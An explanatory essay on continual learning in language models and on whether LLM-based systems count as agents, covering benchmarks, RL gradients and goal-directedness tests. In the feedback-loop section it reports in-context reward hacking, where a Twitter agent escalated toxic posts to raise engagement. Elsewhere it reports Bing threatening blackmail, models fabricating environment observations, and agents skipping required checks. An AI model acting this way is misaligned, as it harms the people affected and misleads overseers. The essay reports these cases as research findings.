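In self-distillation, the model is its own teacher. After a failed attempt, the program gives a copy of the model extra information, such as the error message or a successful attempt at the same task. It then trains the model, without that information, to match the probabilities the copy assigns to each token. This gives feedback on every token in the attempt, whereas a success score covers only the attempt as a whole. The method works only if the copy makes good use of the extra information.

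Test-time training can use the text that the model is reading. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, chose one matrix that already exists in many of a transformer's layers, the last one in the component that transforms each vector after attention. The program processes a chunk of text, updates this matrix, and uses the new version for the next chunk. The update is

W ← W + η Σ vₜzₜᵀ

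where η is the learning rate, zₜ is the vector that enters the matrix at position t, and vₜ is a target vector that includes information about the token after t. The sum runs over the chunk, and chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

Suppose "Marta Quill" appears in an early chunk. The update links the vector at "Marta" to "Quill", so when "Marta" appears in a later chunk, the matrix raises the score of "Quill". Feng and colleagues prove that this happens on average, with almost no change to other tokens' scores, if different tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors and the two occurrences of "Marta" produce similar ones. Earlier methods linked "Marta" to "Marta" itself, which hardly helps predict the surname. After some extra training, the method improved a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

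These changes needn't last. When Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the program reset the matrix before each new input. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that test-time updates typically last for a session, while saved notes and tools can accumulate indefinitely. So a system that changes its weights can still retain less from one week to the next than a frozen model that saves notes. Changes stored in an adapter, however, last as long as someone keeps the file.

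### Catastrophic forgetting

When a system keeps changes to its weights, an update that helps with a new task can destroy its ability to do an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights can show how training on a new task harms performance on an old one. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task is to output 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), which the weights (1, 1) do. The new task is to output 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, training on the new task changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model now outputs 4 on the old task. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but training didn't find them because it used only the error on the new task.

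Most remedies supply that sign or restrict the change. In replay, the program mixes old examples with the new ones, which leads to (3, −1) here. Another method allows only changes that don't affect old answers, so here w₂ must fall by as much as w₁ rises, which also leads to (3, −1). Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, or add new weights and freeze the old ones.

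Forgetting is a problem for language models. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which it got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Another study found that training on a series of tasks also weakened instruction following and safety behaviour. But some apparent forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge and has only stopped responding correctly to a kind of task. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this apparent forgetting.

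Developers don't always have to retrain a model on everything it already learned to add new material. An article in Transformer says they do, and a commenter objected to that claim. In one study that Hou and colleagues describe, models with up to 10 billion parameters learned from large new collections of text and got almost no worse at handling the old kind, after the researchers adjusted the learning rate and mixed in a small share of old text. That worked for long training runs on a great deal of text, but a system that updates itself after every few conversations has much less new text to learn from.

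### How much saved text can do

A system can instead keep its weights fixed and record its experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much leading models gain from this. It has six series of tasks, each with a hidden structure that a system can discover only through experience. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 queries before each answer, and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the table names change, so some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

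To separate learning from ability, they ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. The gain is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has captured 25% of the possible improvement.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, captured 25.4%, compared with 18.2% when the same model kept a notepad instead. A system called ACE, which has GPT-5.4 maintain a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. But with GPT-5.4, a memory product called Mem0 (20.2%) did as well as the full history (20.1%), so selecting memories isn't always worse than keeping everything. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep an early wrong conclusion despite feedback contradicting it.

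These tasks came in series of a few dozen, short enough to keep the full history in context. An assistant that works for a company for a year would produce far more text than fits in its context. The benchmark also didn't test weight updates, so it doesn't show whether they would have captured more of the remaining 75%.

### Context, weights or both

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks involved repairing a Python library called xarray, managing files through simulated apps, measuring temperatures in a text-based laboratory, and correcting queries to a financial database.

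The agent went through the tasks in each environment one at a time, in five different orders. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before the agent could learn from them, so a higher score had to come from experience with earlier tasks. After the scoring, the agent could keep past attempts in its context, update a LoRA adapter, or do both. The table gives success rates in percent. In the rows with context, the agent kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding more when the space was full.

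| | Xarray | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

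Keeping past attempts in context raised the average by 20.6 points, and reinforcement learning alone raised it by 8.2. The two gains overlap, since adding reinforcement learning to context brought only another 2.2 points. That 2.2-point gain is uncertain because, although reinforcement learning helped in four of the five task orders, more than half of the total gain came from one order. The evidence is stronger across all four rules the researchers tried for choosing which attempts to keep. Reinforcement learning raised the average under each of them, by 1.1 to 6.3 points.

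The two kinds of learning also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With past attempts in its context, the agent spent less time searching code, reading documentation and looking around the laboratory, presumably because it already had the information. But it also skipped checks that the current task needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. With reinforcement learning added, the agent still did little searching but resumed much of the checking.

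One of the file environment's last tasks was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In the sample attempt with context only, the agent asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. With reinforcement learning added, it asked for the correct share, $29.75, and read the requests back before finishing. Over 16 attempts with each method, adding reinforcement learning raised the share in which the agent inspected the result from 6% to 44%, and successes rose from 10 to 16. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher success rates. In one database task, every attempt failed, whether or not the agent ran a query, because the grader expected the rows in an order that the instructions didn't specify.

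They also ran a version of the clear-and-retest check, removing either the saved attempts or the adapter from agents that had learned in both ways, then retesting them on tasks they had already practised. For one agent on the xarray repairs, success was 43.8% with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the saved attempts alone, so some of the improvement was in the weights. On the file tasks, the adapter alone did worse than the original model, and the saved attempts alone kept most of the benefit. Since the agents had practised these tasks, part of what remained after the removals may be memorised answers.

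The comparison favours context because the series were short, with 21 to 44 tasks. Context did worst relative to reinforcement learning on the longest series, the database tasks. The comparison also favours reinforcement learning, which had 32 attempts at every task to learn from, each in a fresh copy of the environment. A company can't repeat real interactions in this way, because it can't send the same customer many different replies to find out which works best.

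### A case where changing the weights did better

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for situations that happen only once. Because new attempts are scarce, the system stores each one and uses it for several gradient steps. The model keeps serving users during training, and the program swaps in each updated adapter when it is ready. With one of the training methods, reusing attempts for up to 25 updates improved results, but keeping them longer made training unstable because they came from an outdated version of the model.

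In the test, Qwen3-8B had to follow several complex rules while another model, which adapted as Qwen3-8B improved, tried to talk it into breaking them. Before any learning, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 27.2% of cases. The researchers gave it 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

| | Success on later, unseen groups | Final success on all groups | Lost on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
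| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

By the end, the system had trained on all five groups, so the final scores include familiar scenarios. Scores on groups it had not yet trained on are a fairer test of learning, and self-distillation scored more than twice as high as examples in context on those too.

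This is nearly the reverse of the other study, where context did far better than any weight update and self-distillation alone didn't help. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A model can look up the layout of a code library in its context, but resisting a persistent manipulator is more like a habit, which a few examples may not be enough to change. The training also differed. Mirtaheri and colleagues took three gradient steps per task with self-distillation, while Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt in use for up to 50. Nobody has separated these explanations, and the favourable result comes from a single task and was reported by the system's developers.

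### Which method suits which kind of change

Harrington and colleagues tested eight methods under several kinds of change, mostly using Qwen3-8B. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, rewrite the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly revises its instructions and keeps the version that scores best.

In the test on new domains, the model was trained first on tool use, then on financial questions, then on biology. GEPA raised the score on financial questions by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT, a form of self-distillation in which the model from the previous stage is the teacher, was the only method whose final scores in all three subjects were at or above their starting levels.

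The same caution hurt performance when facts changed. The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to ask about facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO did best at learning new facts while retaining old ones, but it averaged only 1.6 points above the untrained model on new facts.

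GRPO did badly, however, on a test with noisy feedback, in which the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. A good prediction can still turn out wrong, and GRPO then trains the model away from it. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from roughly 50% to about 62%. This accuracy is hard to interpret because the proportion of stocks that rise varies from year to year.

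In the last test, each step depended on what the agent had already done, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The researchers tried only two methods, and both helped. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model a playbook of lessons raised its success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success from zero to 40%, though it succeeded on 6.7% of ten-step chains. We can't tell from this whether keeping notes or changing weights works better, because the models were different and only the smaller one learned from a stronger agent.

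Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these situations. This is consistent with ACE's weak results in *Continual Learning Bench*. It doesn't contradict the strong results for context, because GEPA and ACE compress experience into instructions, whereas the best systems in the other two comparisons kept the original record. Harrington and colleagues describe SDPO as learning from pairs of better and worse answers, while Mirtaheri and colleagues use the name for self-distillation with hindsight, so their SDPO results aren't comparable.

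### Does the gap matter?

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years. In August, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer, which reports all three views, also quotes people who doubt that a solution is necessary. One of them, Nathan Lambert, expects larger models with the existing workarounds to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

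The published research of 2026 gives little support to Douglas's forecast, though he didn't define "satisfying". In June, Asawa and colleagues still called continual learning an open problem, with the best system capturing a quarter of the possible improvement. In November, Mirtaheri and colleagues were still comparing basic methods on a small model. Companies may have better systems that they haven't published.

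Lambert's view has held up better in one respect, because keeping a full record in context takes few resources, works with existing models and beat most of the alternatives. But a 25% gain falls far short of what an employee would learn about a database after using it for months. Whether Patel is right depends on what the work requires. Notes may be enough if an assistant mainly needs information about where things are, but the results from Fallah and colleagues suggest that changing the weights can matter a great deal when it needs a new habit or skill.

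### Safety tests on a system that keeps changing

Developers test a model before release on the assumption that users will get the same model. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that continual learning undermines this assumption. Transformer quotes her as saying that if a model keeps training after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

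Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure. If the tests resemble real use, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. Once its weights change, that figure applies only to the old version. The new version may be just as safe, but training can weaken safety behaviour as a side effect. Users could also weaken it deliberately by feeding the system examples of bad behaviour. If each of 500 customers has a separate adapter, there are 500 models to test.

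Saved text can change behaviour too, as the skipped database checks show, so a frozen model with a memory isn't exactly the system the developer tested either. But a tester can read the notes, delete them, or give the same notes to the same model and see what happens. Nobody can read an adapter this way, though developers can save a copy of it before each update, rerun a fixed set of tests, and go back to the old copy if the results get worse. This works best for common failures, because a rare one may not show up in a test short enough to run after every update.

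Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The preamble explains adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model with frozen weights still falls under the definition.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might rank graduates of one college too low. The company then hires few of them, the tool trains on those decisions, and it ranks the college's graduates even lower. Under Article 43, changes that the developer planned and documented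 in the original assessment don't require a new one.

The Act doesn't specify whether a system with frozen weights and a memory file "continues to learn". Even with frozen weights, the hiring tool could produce the same feedback loop by writing "graduates of this college rarely get hired" in its notes and reading that before the next ranking. Regulators who counted only weight changes as learning would miss this case.

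## How to judge whether a text generator is an agent

A hiring tool with frozen weights can affect whom a company employs, but few people would call it an agent. People are more likely to use the word for an assistant that books train tickets or repairs code on its own. Whether the word fits depends on which part of the system they mean and what they require of an agent. People often argue about language models without settling either question.

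### Which part is the agent?

Suppose a railway offers a booking assistant called Max. The developer's prompt describes Max as a cheerful expert who finds customers the cheapest ticket. "Agent" could refer to the model's weights, to the character Max, or to the whole system, which includes a program that runs the model and can pay for tickets.

The weights do nothing on their own. Max is a character in the text, and the same weights could produce a surly ticket inspector with a different prompt. But the complete system can spend a customer's money. Someone who says "it's only a file of numbers" and someone who says "it bought me the wrong ticket" may both be right, because the first is talking about the weights and the second about the system.

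### Three definitions and their verdicts

The textbook sense of "agent" mentioned earlier requires only that a system perceive its surroundings and act on them. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, adds a goal. It describes an agent as a language model together with its context and its tools, and writes the choice of the next action as

aₜ ~ π(· | G, T, Cₜ₋₁)

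where G is the goal, T the available tools and Cₜ₋₁ the context just before the choice. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, much as a language model does for tokens. A system can fit this formula and still be hopeless at reaching G.

A second approach treats agency as a matter of degree. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The paper considers this a key property of agents and separates it from skill, so a weak chess player who tries hard is more goal-directed than a strong one who plays carelessly.

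*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three icy squares and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe got wider.

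The table applies the three definitions to one base model, first on its own and then inside a program that gives it a goal and carries out its commands.

| An agent is a system that… | Base model continuing a prompt | The same model in a loop with a goal and tools |
|---|---|---|
| acts on its observations, toward a stated goal | Not an agent | An agent |
| uses its capabilities to reach a given goal | No goal to measure against | An agent to some degree |
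| would act differently if its actions had different effects | Not an agent | An agent only if it responds to the change |

Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a change in the effects of its actions unless it were retrained. They compare it to a thermostat, which would keep switching the heater in the same way even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room. By the same reasoning, the training process that produced the frozen policy also counts as an agent.

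But a frozen language model can get information about a change from its input, without retraining. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt once they are told about a change, and they note that natural language is an easy way to tell them. If a model's input says that the "left" and "right" commands have been swapped, and the model then writes "left" to go right, it meets the same standard. So even the strictest of these definitions doesn't automatically exclude frozen models.

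### Simulators, roles and authors

Much of the theory about agency in language models concerns base models. A base model learns from text by people with incompatible aims, and it can write a detective's plan to catch a murderer and then the murderer's plan to escape. Neither character's goal can be the model's goal, since it writes both plans equally readily.

Shanahan and colleagues therefore call the combination of base model, token-sampling loop and user interface a simulator, and the characters it produces "simulacra". They credit this picture to *Simulators*, an essay Janus posted on the LessWrong forum in 2022. In their account, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, and there is no true self behind the characters. They also compare a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre. The prompt sketches a role, and each line narrows down the many versions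 of it that are possible. This explains how Microsoft's Bing chatbot could threaten one user with blackmail and profess love to another in early 2023. The training text contains many stories about rogue computers and rejected lovers, and a conversation can drift into either kind.

The role-play view also suggests how to tell different kinds of false statement apart. If a chatbot is making something up, its answer will vary widely when regenerated several times. If its weights contain outdated information, the answers will agree, as when a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup keeps naming France as champions. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent with any one customer, but it has to tell different lies to customers who know different things. A tester can catch it by posing as one buyer who knows only the car's mileage and another who knows only its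 age, then checking whether it lies to each about the fact they don't know.

The role-play view is less helpful when a chatbot can do things like send email or access a bank account. Its role-played actions then have real consequences, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does "starts to look a little moot". They also limit their argument to base models and say that reinforcement learning may blur the line between simulator and character. If post-training leads a model to write the same character with the same aims under almost any prompt, those aims are a property of the weights in a way that the detective's aims are not.

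Calling a model a simulator doesn't explain what it computes, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether it represents its characters internally. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text, because this helps predict what that person will write next.

Andreas demonstrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without identifying the authors. Of the articles the model then wrote, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and the other 36% only with an author who believes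 everything. A probe could identify the kind of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in the average state for the first kind, it wrote as that kind of author 89% of the time. He says the model can be made to act like an agent but isn't one, because the model as a whole has no coherent view of the encyclopedia's world.

Andreas finds similar effects in models trained on real text. One model, trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, had a single unit that distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, and setting its value controlled the tone of the model's writing. Another study used questions that people on the web often answer wrongly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered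 it to under 20%.

A sceptic could answer that tone is a property of the review, so a model can track it without representing an author. Andreas himself describes the evidence as narrow slices of belief and intention. Inferring a goal is also different from having one, since a chess player can work out an opponent's plan without sharing it. That difference matters less in practice, though. If the model infers a player's plan and writes the next move, and a program plays that move, the plan advances whether or not the model has the goal itself.

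### Predicting people and "only continuing text"

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects to calling language models simulators or imitators. Predicting what a particular person wrote can be much harder than producing something a human might have written, which is all that imitation requires. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, and one line is "3233, 53, 61". The writer may have picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model given only "3233" has to find the factors to predict the rest of the line.

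Yudkowsky also imagines an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes he will make. She can play him convincingly without being error-prone herself. For the same reason, we can't infer a model's abilities or goals from the characters it writes. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained to predict human text, which is a different and harder task than being human, came to think the way people do.

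A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accused him of sliding from the claim that the training task is prediction to the bolder claim that the trained model is a predictor and not a simulator. The first claim is true, but it doesn't establish the second. Another commenter pointed out that practically every task, including calculating digits of pi, leaves room to exceed human ability, so text prediction isn't special in this respect. Yudkowsky's distinction does show that training doesn't limit a model to the ability of the people it learned from, but it leaves open whether the model has goals.

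The deflationary view holds that asking about a model's goals is a mistake, because the model only continues text. On this view, it writes "I want to help" for the same reason it writes "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is". The reader who replied to Piper argued that post-training only shifts the probabilities. Scott Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten that a human brain is also a predictor at one level of description, since it predicts its next sensation, and nobody concludes from this that people have no goals.

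His comparison shows that one system can both predict and have goals, but it gives no reason to think that a language model does both. The deflationary view also doesn't help a customer decide which of Max's actions to worry about, because Max "only continues text" both when it chats about the weather and when it writes the command that pays for a ticket.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

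All these arguments apply most directly to base models, and reinforcement learning changes what the training rewards. Pretraining raises the probability of text that already exists, and the model's predictions have no influence on that text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text y in response to a prompt x, a grader gives it a reward R(y), and the program adjusts the weights to maximise the expected reward

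J = Σ p(y | x) R(y)

where the sum runs over every text the model could write. The weights now determine which texts occur as well as how probable each one is. Everitt and colleagues build the same feature into their measure of performance, which adds up the rewards that follow from a policy's own actions.

To increase J, the program needs its gradient. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, and log p(y | x) is a sum over the tokens of y, so

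∇J = Σ p(y | x) R(y) [∇ log p(y₁ | x) + … + ∇ log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The reward for the whole text multiplies the term for every token, including the first, so an early token can gain probability because of what came after it.

In the dog example, the model writes "ran" after "The dog" with probability 0.3, and "away" after "ran" with probability 0.9. Suppose the reward is 1 if the text says "ran away" and 0 otherwise. The expected reward after "The dog" is then 0.27. It rises by 0.63 to 0.9 if the next word is "ran", and falls by 0.27 to 0 if the next word is "sat" or "slept". Training on this reward therefore makes "ran" more likely, even though "ran" gets no reward by itself. Raising its probability to 0.6 doubles the expected reward to 0.54. In pretraining, as explained earlier, the same sort of change only makes the predictions worse.

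When a model uses tools, training can reinforce its outputs for the results they produce outside the model. If the model writes a search command, the search engine returns a page that helps it answer, and the answer earns a reward, then training makes the search command more likely.

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text that already exists, not for influencing anything. People sometimes conclude that a language model can't be trying to influence anything, but this doesn't follow for models that have since had reinforcement learning, which include the leading assistants of 2026. Evidence from GPT-3 or any other base model doesn't carry over to these models either.

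Reinforcement learning may not always produce an agent. Training adjusts the model according to the consequences of its actions, but once its weights are frozen, the model may have learned only habits that were rewarded in training. If every locked door in training had a key nearby, a model could learn either to look for a way through doors or to fetch keys, and its training scores would be the same. A room with a key and no door would reveal the difference, because a model that had learned to fetch keys would still fetch the key.

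### An agent loop, step by step

An agent loop needs no change to the weights. Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in a simulated world of blocks, where a model could be asked to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. One run might go like this:

1. The program writes the instructions at the start of the context. They list the allowed actions, such as measuring or stacking a block, and warn that measurements are noisy. The goal comes next: build the highest two-block tower.
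2. The model generates text in the usual way. It writes some reasoning about which blocks might be tallest, and then the action "measure a".
3. The program finds the action in the text and carries it out, which gives a height of 9.6 cm.
4. The program appends this observation to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context, which now contains the goal, its own earlier reasoning and action, and the result. It may measure block a again or move on to block b.
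6. After more rounds, the model writes "stack a on c". The program updates the simulated blocks and reports the new state, and the run ends when the tower is finished or the program reaches a limit on steps.

The goal is near the beginning of the context, and the newest observation is at the end. Between them are the model's actions, each followed by its result. If the program drops the oldest text to save space, it may drop the goal.

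The model receives observations as text, so it can also write them itself. Everitt and colleagues found that reasoning models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made those models hard to test. A program can guard against this by stopping the model as soon as it has written an action.

The context can also contain rules for adapting. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes the prompt for an agent that plays a science game called DiscoveryWorld. At each turn, the model writes a brief thought, one action and a prediction of what the world will reveal. The prompt includes an instruction to change strategy if the last action failed. An agent that follows this instruction will look adaptive, but part of that adaptiveness comes from whoever wrote the instruction.

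*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that goes further by experimenting. It works out the hidden rules of business software by changing a field in a record and looking for other changes that it didn't make. If it edits the quantity on an order and the total changes too, it writes down a rule linking them, which it can later refine or retire. The language model's weights never change, but the complete system responds when its actions start to have different effects, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. It can do this only during the discovery stage. In the next stage, it answers questions from its finished rules and can't experiment, so it would miss any later change.

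### Feedback through the world

In the block world, an action affects only the blocks. When an agent acts on people or on live software, the effects of its actions can come back in its input and push it further in the same direction. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) includes the example of an agent that has to increase engagement on Twitter. The program puts the agent's earlier posts back in the context, and the agent makes the next ones more controversial. Engagement goes up, but so does the toxicity of the posts.

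Suppose the first post gets 10 replies, a sharper one gets 40, and an insulting one gets 90. A frozen model can work out what to try next if its context includes those numbers and an instruction to get more replies. It can do this without a lasting desire to insult people or any training to be rude. The harm grows because each round starts from the most provocative post so far.

Pan and colleagues warned that tests on a fixed set of prompts miss such effects, because the model's output doesn't affect later prompts. The models they tested are old now, but the mechanism depends more on the feedback loop than on the model. Inputs can also come from other agents, whose messages may depend on what the first agent wrote.

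### Tests of goal-directedness

A system inside a loop can still pursue its goal half-heartedly. Everitt and colleagues measured this by comparing what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the model actually reaches 16.5 cm. It has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. To estimate how high the model could build at full ability, the researchers tested each skill separately. For measuring, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that carefully.

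In tests run in March and April 2025, most of the eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements of each block's height when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. The typical error of a measurement is 10% of the block's height, so a model that measured each block once would rank a 9 cm block above a 10 cm block about 23% of the time. With ten measurements of each block, that would fall to about 1%.

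The long context didn't explain the shortfall. In another task, the models had to plan two towers of similar height and build them while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to what their abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the measure probably reflects the models and not only the tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell well short of using its full abilities.

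A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those aims very effectively. The models they tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are of historical interest, but the method still applies.

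*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was following its goal or familiar patterns. The model had to move one step at a time through a grid with walls to reach a goal square. It did worse on larger and more crowded grids, but the researchers found no significant difference when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than following a habit such as moving toward one corner.

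They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. In a third kind of grid, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. So the model could pursue a subgoal it needed, but it was also drawn to keys that served no purpose, and neither goal-directedness nor habit alone accounts for both results.

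Arghal and colleagues point out that behaviour alone can mislead in both directions. An agent that has the goal may fail because the task is too hard, and an agent with a different goal may behave well because that happens to be useful. They therefore also trained probes on the model's internal vectors, and could recover a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The vectors held more about the overall layout before the model wrote its reasoning and more about the next move afterwards. The model's actions mostly agreed with the map but, as with the rhyme experiments, probes alone don't show that the model uses this information.

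### Four checks on a real system

Anyone who can run a system many times can adapt these tests. Take Max, whose prompt asks for the cheapest ticket.

The first check is to change the goal by asking for the fastest journey, then for something unusual, such as the route with the longest stop in York. If Max keeps booking the cheapest train, its behaviour doesn't depend on the stated goal, even if it looked purposeful before.

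The next step is to make payment fail for the cheapest ticket and see whether Max finds the second cheapest, repeats the failed payment, or does something nobody authorised, such as charging a different card. Before blaming a failure on lack of purpose, we should test whether Max can find the second-cheapest ticket when that is the whole task. It also helps to add a distraction like the useless key, such as a "special offer" button that saves no money.

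An experimenter can apply the definition from Kenton and colleagues by changing what an action does. They can swap the effects of the "single" and "return" buttons and tell Max about the swap in half of the runs. A system that adapts only when told depends on someone to inform it, while one that also adapts in the other runs has noticed the change from the results.

The final test is whether the behavior persists after the context is cleared, as with the taxi claims. Suppose Max tends to steer customers toward one train company. A tester can delete its saved notes, start a new conversation with a prompt that never mentions Max or that company, and ask for travel advice many times. If the preference disappears, it came from the prompt or the notes, and the railway can remove it by editing text. If it persists under many unrelated prompts, it probably comes from the weights, and giving Max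 a new name and personality won't remove it.
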